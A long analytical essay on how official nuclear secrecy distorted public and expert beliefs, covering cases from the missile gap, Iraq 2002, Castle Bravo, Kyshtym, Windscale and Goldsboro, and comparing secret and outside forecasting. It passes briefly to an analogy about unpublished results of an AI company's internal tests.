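Soviet secrecy was the main reason U.S. intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force. In February 1960, the midpoint of their estimated range for mid-1961 was 170 ICBM launchers, but the true number was 4. After satellites and the spy Oleg Penkovsky provided better information, the midpoint fell to about 18, which removed more than 90 percent of the error.

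American classification had much less effect on the number. If the public had seen every agency's forecast in August 1960, it would have learned that the experts were guessing, but the forecasts ranged from roughly 50 to 200, and the middle of that range was still about thirty times too high.

Self-interest explains most of the disagreement among the agencies. The Air Force wanted bombers and missiles of its own, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Their missile forecasts differed by a factor of four, though they had the same evidence. But even the services that gained from a low number guessed more than ten times too high, so self-interest can't explain the whole error. It may also have doubled the figure in the press, where Alsop's 1,000 missiles for 1961 was twice the highest official projection.

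The Soviets also had a stake in what Americans believed about their missiles. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. A government that wants to look strong has reason to show off whatever it has, so a lack of visible missiles should have lowered the estimates somewhat. But the Soviets also had to hide real missile sites to protect them from attack. According to a 1968 review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the estimators decided that they couldn't treat a lack of evidence as evidence of absence.

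### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb spread among scientists rather than the public, which didn't know anyone was building one. In 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and continued only a modest research effort. The Allied scientists who had joined the Manhattan Project to beat Hitler to the bomb didn't know about that decision.

Their fear was reasonable at first. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, as well as uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. But Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, went through German journals and university lecture lists and found most of the country's physicists teaching in their usual places. This suggested that Germany had no large bomb project, much as the disappearance of articles had led Flerov to guess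 at a Western one. Still, nobody could rule out a small, well-hidden project that had found a cheaper method.

By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb, but General Groves wouldn't rely on that. In November the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists following the Allied armies, found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Because of the need-to-know rule, most of the scientists designing the American bomb at Los Alamos didn't hear about this. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who did learn that the Germans had given up, left the project at the end of the year.

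German secrecy kept the fear of a German atomic bomb going for about 29 months, from mid-1942 until the Allies captured German documents at Strasbourg. Allied secrecy then prolonged it for about six more, until Germany surrendered. Leaks and publicity played no part. If the British conclusion of early 1944 was good enough to share, Allied secrecy accounts for nearly half of the total time.

### Iraq in 2002

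On 1 October 2002, ten days before Congress finished voting to authorise war, the American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later the CIA published a White Paper on the same subject. Their treatment of nuclear weapons differed in several ways:

| Question | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will Iraq have a bomb this decade? | "We judge" that it probably will if left unchecked, with a pointer to a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau | It probably will if left unchecked, with no "we judge" and no pointer |
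| Has it restarted its programme? | Most agencies think so, from about December 1998; the State bureau finds the evidence inadequate | "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons" |
| What are its aluminium tubes for? | Most agencies say centrifuges to enrich uranium; the Energy Department and the State bureau disagree | Most specialists say centrifuges; "some" say conventional weapons |
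| When could it make a bomb without foreign uranium or plutonium? | 2007 to 2009 | The last half of the decade |

The claim that all experts agreed was just about defensible, because the State Department's analysts did think that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons. But they doubted that he had restarted a full programme to build them, and the public version blurred the difference. It also attributed the doubts about the tubes only to "some", without naming the Energy Department. Naming it would have given those doubts far more weight, because it employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists.

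The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report found that the White Paper misrepresented the agencies' views to the public by removing caveats such as "we judge". The White Paper also left out the names of dissenting agencies and omitted the dissent about Iraq's drone aircraft entirely. The committee criticised the secret version at least as strongly. It found that the tubes were for conventional rockets and that the evidence didn't support the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

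Iraqi secrecy explains part of this mistake. After inspectors left in 1998, the United States had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. Saddam was also happy for Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons. But the committee also blamed analysts' shared assumption that the programmes existed, which led them to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation.

Because the US intelligence estimate of Iraq's nuclear program was classified, the public saw a version that sounded more confident than the original. Publishing the original would have shown that the agencies disagreed, though most of them would still have been wrong. Security was a poor reason to leave out the State Department's dissent, since the White House released it in July 2003, after the invasion.

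Officials also disclosed intelligence selectively. On 8 September 2002 the New York Times, citing administration officials, reported that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were centrifuge parts. Vice President Cheney discussed the story on television the same day, as if it were independent evidence for the administration's claim.

### Would politics have produced the fear anyway?

The obvious objection is that secrecy was merely convenient for politicians and armed services, who wanted a threat and would have found one anyway.

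The missile gap gives this view some support. When the bomber gap proved false, the fear shifted to missiles almost at once. British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, so Soviet secrecy did not make the high American estimate inevitable. Day's *Of myths and missiles* recounts that Kennedy kept warning of a missile gap during the 1960 campaign even after Dulles had briefed him privately on Soviet missiles. His persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the official estimate at the time still projected a large Soviet force.

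The 1968 review in the CIA file also plays down the estimates' role, describing them as a contributor to the crisis but not its cause. It puts more weight on the shock of Soviet successes and on public comparisons with American plans. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Sputnik would certainly have frightened people whatever the estimates contained.

However, the claim of a missile gap didn't last once there was good evidence against it. On 25 September 1961 Alsop, who had done as much as anyone to spread the claim, reported that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. In October the Pentagon announced that the United States was ahead, and the issue faded. Kennedy had won his election by then, which made the claim easier to give up. The American missile build-up continued anyway, so politics may explain the demand for weapons better than it explains the belief in the gap.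 The German case also shows that an enemy's secrecy could badly frighten scientists without an election or a press campaign.

Politics had the largest role in Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency publicly told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The American government had accepted and announced the reassuring evidence in 1961, but this time Cheney said on television that the agency's head was wrong. The invasion began a few days later.

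## When did nuclear secrecy make the public fear too little?

The missile gap was a fear about Soviet weapons. American officials had much less to gain from public fear of their own weapons, and within a month of the bombing of Hiroshima, General Groves was telling reporters that the bomb's radiation had killed nobody.

### Radiation sickness after Hiroshima

In August 1945 Japanese radio reported that survivors of the explosions were falling ill and dying days later. The Associated Press suggested that the cause was well known in American radiation laboratories. On 25 August Groves telephoned Charles Rea, who ran the hospital at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. Rea was a surgeon with no expertise in radiation, according to Malloy's *A Very Pleasant Way to Die*. He told Groves that the victims "just got a good thermal burn", and Groves complained that the Japanese were trying to "create sympathy"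 (*Memorandum of Telephone conversations between General Groves and Lt. Col. Rea*, 1945).

On 31 August Groves told a press conference that radiation had caused no deaths. A memo by four of his scientists, dated the next day, concluded that it had caused some. Kaplan (2023) recounts in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* that George Kistiakowsky, who had coordinated their work at Los Alamos, hesitated to pass the memo on because Groves had already "stuck his neck out by a mile". The public denial therefore made it harder for evidence to reach Groves.

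On 27 November 1945 Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, wrote to its director, General Leslie Groves, about some 4,000 hospital patients in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. About 1,300 showed effects of radiation, and roughly half of those had died. The next day Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that such casualties were "relatively small" and that doctors called radiation "a very pleasant way to die". Kaplan calls this wilful deception. Groves may not yet have read Warren's letter, but his survey teams had already confirmed delayed deaths from radiation.

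Part of Groves's testimony was sound. The bombs had burst high in the air and left little radioactivity on the ground, and the surveys rightly rebutted rumours that the cities would be uninhabitable for 70 years. The public also got a quick correction on 6 December, when Philip Morrison, a physicist who had surveyed the damage in Japan, contradicted Groves before the same committee.

Secrecy had also kept some very senior insiders ignorant. Malloy found that President Truman and his closest advisers knew almost nothing about radiation when they decided to use the bomb, because the project had compartmentalized its medical research. Warren had warned Groves in July that the first test, in New Mexico, had dropped potentially very hazardous dust over a band almost 90 miles long. Groves told the senators that a bomb exploded near the ground would leave an area unsafe for months, nine years before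 the United States exploded one on a coral reef.

### Castle Bravo

The test, code-named Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

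Insiders knew the yield could be this high. Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent its scientific leaders an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which they didn't expect but wanted the safety plans to allow for. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history published by the Defense Department, argues that the real mistake concerned fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud. Forecasters hadn't adequately considered debris from the top of the cloud, which spread through the stratosphere and came down on inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet think it would have reached the islands even at the expected yield.

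Over the next few days the task force removed 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. On 11 March the Commission announced that "routine atomic tests" had unexpectedly exposed them to some radioactivity, and added, "There were no burns." *Press Release* (Montgomery, 1954) sent that text to units at the test site and ordered them to say nothing beyond it. The secret came out three days later, when a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, reached port with a contaminated crew of 23.

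On 31 March the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss (1954), in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, gave a longer account. Several of his claims were wrong or misleading:

| Strauss's claim | What later evidence showed |
| --- | --- |
| The yield was "about double" the estimate | It was two and a half times the estimate |
| The wind shifted and carried fallout to the islands | The important high-level winds were about 10 degrees off the forecast, within normal error |
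| The boat was "well within the danger area" | It was outside, by 14 miles (National Security Archive) or about 25 (Kunkle and Ristvet) |
| The coral's chemical activity probably caused the crew's skin lesions | Radiation caused them; the crew's dose was about 290 roentgens, against a limit of 3.9 for the Commission's staff |
| The islanders seemed "well and happy" | Many had burns and lost patches of hair |

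Some of these may have been honest mistakes. But the task force told the Commission on 9 April that the winds had differed little from the forecast, and the following February the Commission was still blaming an "unexpected shift". Blaming the wind implied bad luck at one test, when debris from the top of the cloud was a danger with any very large bomb exploded near the ground.

Strauss also left out Ailuk, an atoll with a listed population of 401. The task force expected people there to receive a lifetime dose of nearly 20 roentgens, about five times the limit for its own personnel. It had two ships available to evacuate them but decided not to, which Kunkle and Ristvet think was arguably wrong. Because they include Ailuk, they put the number of overexposed people on the islands at about 665, compared with the 264 Strauss mentioned.

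By May the Commission's doctors privately thought it "unwise to assume at this point that all [the fishermen] will recover." Officials told the congressional committee on atomic energy this and asked it to keep quiet. The boat's radio operator died in September, though American doctors blamed his medical treatment more than the fallout. The American press was a weak check on this secrecy. A memo by Southwick (1954), *A.P. Story on Marshallese Natives*, shows that in June the Associated Press submitted its stories about the islanders to the Commission for review before publication.

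### How outsiders worked out the fallout

For security reasons, American specialists refused to tell the fishermen's doctors what was in the ash. But the ash was in Japan, which had no atomic secrecy law, so Japanese chemists analysed it and published the results. They found uranium-237 in the ash, which forms when very fast neutrons hit ordinary uranium.

Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, used the Japanese data to work out how the bomb was built. Much of its energy came from splitting a layer of ordinary uranium around the fusion fuel, so it produced far more radioactive fallout than a weapon powered mainly by fusion. The American security concern was genuine because the ash revealed part of the design. But once foreign chemists had samples, withholding the analysis from the doctors protected very little.

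Strauss had said that ocean currents would make the contamination undetectable within 500 miles. That summer a Japanese research ship, the *Shunkotsu Maru*, found radioactive seawater more than 600 miles from Bikini. In November Ralph Lapp, an American physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that fallout had overturned existing civil defence plans.

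The official figures came out in February 1955, about eleven months after the test. In *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, Strauss (1955) reported that fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival might have depended on evacuation or shelter. In a strip about 140 miles long, nearly everyone who took no precautions would have been at risk of death. He explained the release by saying Americans would want to know the dangers because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. In the same statement, he said American testing had caused no serious public hazard.

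Secrecy explains only part of the public's ignorance. Before the test, government scientists had scaled up fallout data from a small explosion in Nevada, and their map wrongly showed the inhabited atolls well clear of danger, so nobody had a correct forecast to release. But the task force reconstructed the fallout pattern within several days of the explosion, so secrecy explains most of the eleven months of public ignorance that followed.

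### Three accidents

The Soviet Union and Britain each had a serious nuclear accident in the autumn of 1957, less than two weeks apart. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals. The explosion contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long, and the authorities eventually moved some 10,000 people. The Soviet government said nothing about the accident until June 1989.

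The CIA had reports of the 1957 explosion by about 1960 but didn't publicise them. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in a magazine article, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then searched Soviet journals for studies of how radioactive strontium and caesium move through plants and animals. The studies left out how the contamination began, but their details helped reveal its scale and location. One team had caught so many large pike that the lake must have been far too big for a deliberate experiment, and the species in other papers suggested that the site was in the Urals. The CIA released some of its files in 1977 after a freedom of information request.

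The British accident was a fire on 10 October in a reactor that made plutonium for bombs at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The government couldn't hide the fire, because it had to ban the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the inquiry led by William Penney, the head of Britain's bomb programme. Macmillan was trying to persuade Congress to resume sharing nuclear secrets with Britain and feared that the report would shake American confidence. A shorter public version focused on errors of judgement by the staff. The full report, released in January 1988, described the poor instruments and weak organisation in much more detail.

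The fire had also released polonium, which Britain was making in the reactor for bomb triggers. In the early 1980s, government scientists left the polonium out of their estimate of the fire's likely death toll. They raised the estimate after John Urquhart, an outside researcher, pointed out the omission.

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. The Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In a 1962 book, Lapp wrote that the fall had set off five of the six safety devices on one of the bombs. Parker Jones supervised weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American bombs. In a secret 1969 assessment, he corrected Lapp's count of safety devices from six to four. He wrote that three had been of no use and that one low-voltage switch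 had prevented a catastrophe. He thought an electrical short during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed that switch.

The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request, and newspapers reported it in September 2013, more than 52 years after the accident. Lapp had the number of devices wrong, but his account was much closer to the truth than the Air Force's reassurance.

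### The size of the Soviet arsenal

In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked in 1986 at about 45,000 warheads. Western analysts had generally estimated about 12,000 fewer, so by his figure they had missed more than a quarter of the stockpile. Mikhailov published no records to support this, and later independent estimates put the peak nearer 40,000, which would reduce the error to less than a fifth.

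The analysts counted missile silos, submarines and bombers in satellite photographs, then multiplied by the number of warheads each was likely to carry. This method is much weaker for short-range weapons, spares and old warheads in storage awaiting dismantling.

Another 12,000 warheads would have made little difference to the outcome of a nuclear war in 1986, since either side could already destroy the other many times over. The extra warheads mattered more after 1991, when the main worry was that someone might steal or sell one. The public had the wrong figure for seven years after the peak, including the two years when the number mattered most.

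### Do governments hide their own dangers and exaggerate their rivals'?

A simple explanation for most of the cases so far is that secrecy hides the dangers a government creates and exaggerates those its rivals create. The first half is well supported, since American, British and Soviet officials all concealed hazards they had created. Sudha Setty, in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, notes that officials have used nuclear secrecy to cover up malfunctions that did serious harm to people and the environment.

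Officials sometimes kept nuclear information secret for reasons other than security. The Atomic Energy Commission suppressed records of experiments in which doctors injected patients with plutonium, as Roebke (2021) notes in *To the Grave*. A 1947 Commission memo gave public opinion and the risk of lawsuits as the reasons for withholding such documents.

The evidence that secrecy makes the public overestimate foreign nuclear threats is much weaker. The missile gap and the 2002 Iraq estimate fit, but the Soviet stockpile doesn't, because outsiders underestimated it. Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War doesn't fit either, because inspectors later found a far larger nuclear programme than Western intelligence had expected. Kyshtym fits least well, because the CIA kept quiet about evidence of a nuclear disaster that would have embarrassed the Soviet Union. The CIA may have wanted to protect its sources,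 but critics suspected that it wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, which would have faced questions about its own waste tanks.

Governments don't always play down their own weapons. At a press conference on 31 March 1954, Strauss told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city". In the autumn of 1957, the Soviet government celebrated its new missile and Sputnik while hiding the explosion at Kyshtym. It benefited when other countries feared its missiles, but news of the explosion would have made its own citizens afraid of its nuclear plants.

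A better rule is that officials hide a danger when public fear of it would hurt them and publicize it when that fear would help them. This explains the Soviet behaviour in 1957 and Macmillan's. It may also explain the CIA's silence, if the critics were right. It does not explain the stockpile case, where Western analysts couldn't see into the storage bunkers.

The rule also says little about how long a danger stays hidden. That seems to depend more on whether it leaves evidence outside the holder's control:

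| Danger | Earliest substantial outside account | Official disclosure | Official delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation deaths in Japan, 1945 | August 1945 | November–December 1945 | Under 4 months |
| Bravo's fallout, March 1954 | 1954 | February 1955 | 11 months |
| Kyshtym, September 1957 | 1976 | 1977 (CIA files); 1989 (Moscow) | 20 years; almost 32 years |
| Windscale inquiry, October 1957 | None comparable | January 1988 | 30 years |
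| Goldsboro, January 1961 | 1962 | 2013 | 52 years |
| Soviet stockpile peak, 1986 | None comparable | 1993 | 7 years |

The two shortest delays involved sick people and contaminated material that foreign doctors and scientists could examine. At Goldsboro everyone could see the wreckage, but only people who had taken the bomb apart knew about the switch. A frightening result in an AI company's internal tests would be more like the switch, because it could leave no trace outside the company.

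The length of the official delay also overstates how long outsiders had no information. Lapp's account of Goldsboro was in print for half a century before the official assessment became public. But readers could not tell whether the physicist's book or the Air Force's denial was right, so many who had heard about the danger could reasonably have discounted it.

### The dangers that nobody has disclosed

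Somebody eventually revealed the danger in each of these cases, so they can't show how often secrecy hides a danger. If a near miss in 1985 took as long to come out as the Goldsboro assessment, the public would learn of it in 2037. A lack of known accidents from recent decades is therefore weak evidence that weapons became safer. In 1990, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell still found safety problems in the American arsenal.

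The public may be especially slow to learn about hazards to people outside the government. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the US government took more than half a century to release fallout results from 49 Pacific tests conducted in 1956 and 1958. The National Security Archive reports that officials later reclassified some Marshall Islands records that the Energy Department had released in the 1990s, and that a large online collection disappeared in 2013. In late 2021 Congress ordered a study of whether the government could review and declassify the remaining records about the tests there, and the Public Interest Declassification Board (2022) carried it out.

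The sample could also be skewed the other way, because historians and journalists look for cover-ups, and a secret file showing that an official reassurance was correct rarely makes the news. Estimating how often secrecy made the public too calm would require a sample of files chosen without knowing what is in them, and no government has released one.

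## Do people with access to secrets forecast better than outsiders?

In November 1945 General Groves told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb in complete secrecy, and more likely 20, but it took less than four. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves was the only person with access to every part of the Manhattan Project. Several people who knew much less made more accurate forecasts.

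### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. The table compares that date with some of the American forecasts.

| Forecaster | Secret access | Forecast made | Bomb expected | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groves | The whole Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | Limited | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 | Almost 2 years too early |
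| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | Bomb physics | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | Much of the project | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | At least 2 years too late |
| CIA | Intelligence on the Soviet Union | July 1948 | Mid-1953 "most probable" | Almost 4 years too late |

Bethe and Seitz had worked on the bomb, so they were not ordinary outsiders. But a reader with no clearance could follow their published reasoning.

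The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse over time. In October 1946, its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they had settled on mid-1953 as the most likely date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated it again after the test, three days before President Truman announced that it had happened.

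A secret belief about uranium misled Groves. He ran the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and Britain were buying control of the world's ore. In December 1945 he reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945) that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. Few people outside the government knew this. The figure may well have been right, but it covered only existing mines. Before the war, uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. It turned out to be fairly plentiful, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining low-grade but usable ore in the Urals.

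It is hard to say how much of Groves's error came from uranium, because in public he argued from the weakness of Soviet industry. In a 1948 magazine article, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) quotes, he wrote that the Soviets lacked the precision industry, technical skill and scientists to match the American project. He could hardly have mentioned the ore without revealing the monopoly. In September 1945 he had also given the War Department a lower estimate, seven to ten years for a Soviet programme at normal peacetime effort. The two estimates assumed different conditions, so the difference doesn't prove that he exaggerated in public.

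The CIA's analysts trusted the argument that the Soviet Union had too little uranium, even when they had good secret evidence against it. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium. In June the analysts acknowledged that the shipments pointed to two large reactors. But the uranium reserves they had estimated from prewar geological surveys couldn't supply such reactors, so they concluded that the programme was going badly. They set aside their worst case, a bomb in January 1950, which was only about four months after the first Soviet test.

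In the summer of 1948 the analysts raised their estimate of Soviet uranium. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, available from Atomic Archive, shows that they increased the number of bombs they expected but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first. According to another early estimate, in the National Security Archive's collection, "positive reliable intelligence" now supported what had been educated guesses. The intelligence showed that the Soviets had a large heavy-water programme, and the analysts calculated that reactors using only heavy water couldn't make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The evidence of the heavy-water programme was sound, but the Soviets made their first plutonium in a graphite reactor.

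Bethe, Seitz and Leo Szilard did better by relying on general physics. Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years. Fission works the same way in every country, and many of the Manhattan Project's physicists had met their Soviet counterparts between the wars and knew they were good. That was enough to work out, without classified information, that the Soviets would solve the physics within a few years.

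Gordin thinks the physicists were also lucky. The obstacles Groves described were real, and the shortage of uranium did slow the Soviets down. But neither side had expected Stalin to put the bomb ahead of the needs of a ruined country and strip factories from Eastern Europe to build it. The forecasters also didn't allow for the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, although Groves knew more about them than anyone. Some people who predicted "five years" meant a first test and others meant a stockpile, and people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

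The pattern has exceptions. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets wouldn't have a bomb "for a long time to come". Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, describes 1953 as the consensus forecast among scientists as well as officials. The Air Force had secret access and got the date about right, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), but it also stood to benefit from predicting an early Soviet bomb, because it would deliver America's own bombs. The case is good evidence that secret access didn't guarantee accuracy, but with so few forecasters, it is only weak evidence that access made forecasts worse.

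In hindsight, the best guide to when the Soviets would have a bomb was how long the Americans had taken, which was hardly secret after Hiroshima. The Americans had built theirs in about three and a half years without knowing whether it would work. The Soviets, who knew a bomb would work, tested their first almost exactly four years after Hiroshima.

### Counting American warheads

Outsiders have done much better at estimating the size of the American stockpile. In May 2010 the Pentagon announced that it had held 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. Kristensen reported in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that an estimate published in February 2009 by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, was only 87 warheads off, an error of less than 2%.

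Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris combine several sources to make their estimates. Treaty data and official statements show how many missiles, submarines and bombers the United States has and roughly how many warheads each carries. Budget documents and testimony to Congress show which types of warhead the government is refurbishing or retiring. The number of warheads in storage is harder to estimate. *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010* (Norris and Kristensen, 2010) puts the number of operational warheads at 2,468, less than half the total. The official stockpile also includes inactive warheads, which are kept in depots without the tritium gas they need to work properly (Miles, 2010).

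An earlier estimate shows where the method is weak. In *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Today and Tomorrow*, Kristensen estimated the stockpile at 9,900 warheads and expected it to fall to about 5,500 by 2012. The official figure was already below 5,500 in September 2009. The government had retired warheads much sooner than the analysts expected, and outsiders can see little when a warhead in a depot moves from one list to another.

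The analysts later caught a mistake by an official named Cook, who said that the stockpile had shrunk by 87% from its Cold War peak, which implied 4,063 warheads. Kristensen and Norris had estimated 4,650, so Kristensen asked him to check. The right figure was about 85%, which implied roughly 4,688 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*. The match was less exact than it looks, because the percentage was approximate and each percentage point is more than 300 warheads. The government soon released an exact count of 4,804 for September 2013, about 150 above the estimate.

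More recent estimates have been closer. The Biden administration announced a stockpile of 3,750 warheads for September 2020, when the federation's estimate was about 3,800. In 2024 the government gave 3,748 for September 2023, compared with an estimate of 3,708. These tests were easier than the one in 2010 because the analysts could start from the last official count and only had to track changes since then.

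Someone with a clearance could still have looked up the exact number, but an error of 40 or 90 warheads in several thousand makes no difference to most public arguments about the arsenal. Outsiders came this close because the United States publishes so much about its forces. A similar method did much worse on the Soviet stockpile, about which far less had been published.

### The forecasting tournaments

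A single forecast like Groves's can be wrong through bad luck. Forecasting tournaments give a fairer comparison because many people answer many questions. From 2010 the American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a 60% chance. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts in the agencies' market, trading points instead of money.

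Over much the same period IARPA, the agencies' research arm, paid teams of researchers to compete at forecasting world events, using forecasts made by members of the public. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained volunteers, put some of them in teams and gave more weight to forecasts from those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

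Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the project with the classified market in an unpublished 2015 paper. They used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of someone who puts 75% on one of two outcomes and is right: (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Always answering 50% would score 0.5.

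The classified market scored 0.23 and Good Judgment's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower. For questions with two outcomes, that is like the difference between always giving the right answer a 66% chance and always giving it a 73% chance.

Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, showed that the study doesn't support the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The winning method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, gave extra weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. The classified market did none of this. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several other methods did almost as well.

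The 30% figure predates the study. The columnist David Ignatius published it in the Washington Post on 1 November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say they don't know what Ignatius had seen. They defend the 35% result but accept that nobody compared superforecasters alone with the classified market.

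The more useful comparisons hold either the method or the access fixed. Good Judgment also ran its own prediction market, which did about as well as the classified one, so access to secrets made little difference when both groups used a market. Among forecasts from people without access, the weighted poll did much better than the market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. The way of combining forecasts mattered more than access to secrets. Nobody has published a test of a weighted poll of people with clearances, which might have beaten all of them.

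Forecasting method also seems to matter among people who all have clearances. Samotin and colleagues report that the classified prediction market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Mandel doubts that the comparison was fair, because the market attracted analysts who liked making numerical forecasts and may have been better at it (*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, 2019).

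Christian Ruhl, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's article, suggested two reasons why secret information didn't give the classified market a clear lead. Its users may have given secret information too much weight, as the secrecy heuristic would predict. They may also have been forecasting outside their specialties, as when an expert on the Horn of Africa guesses the price of the rouble. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

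The choice of questions probably helped the outsiders. A tournament needs questions that someone can settle within months, usually from the news, so it leaves out questions such as whether a country has a hidden weapons plant. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment admits that the company's forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, such as when leaders base decisions on classified data.

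Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, found that American intelligence agencies don't systematically check the accuracy of their estimates, so most analysts never learn how accurate they are. The classified prediction market did score forecasts, but one official thought that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020. Another official told Samotin and colleagues that middle managers might have feared a record of their mistakes.

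### Ellsberg's warning

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, thought security clearances could make people worse at judging the world. In late 1968, when he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, Henry Kissinger, who was about to join the government, asked his advice on Vietnam. In a passage from his memoir that the blog Phawker reprinted, Ellsberg says he warned Kissinger about the fifteen or twenty special clearances Kissinger would soon receive.

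According to Ellsberg, a newly cleared official who listens to an expert keeps wondering whether the expert would say the same after seeing the secret files. This is so tiring that the official eventually stops listening. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) quotes him telling Kissinger, "You'll become incapable of learning from most people in the world." Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

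This is one man's testimony, published in 2002, more than thirty years after the conversation. Ellsberg had held the highest clearances himself, but he had also become a famous opponent of government secrecy. Groves's low opinion of Soviet scientists fits the warning, since physicists who had met those scientists could have corrected him. The tournament fits it less well, because if clearances had badly damaged people's judgement, the classified market should have done worse than Good Judgment's own market, unless the secrets helped enough to make up for it.

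### When secret access helps

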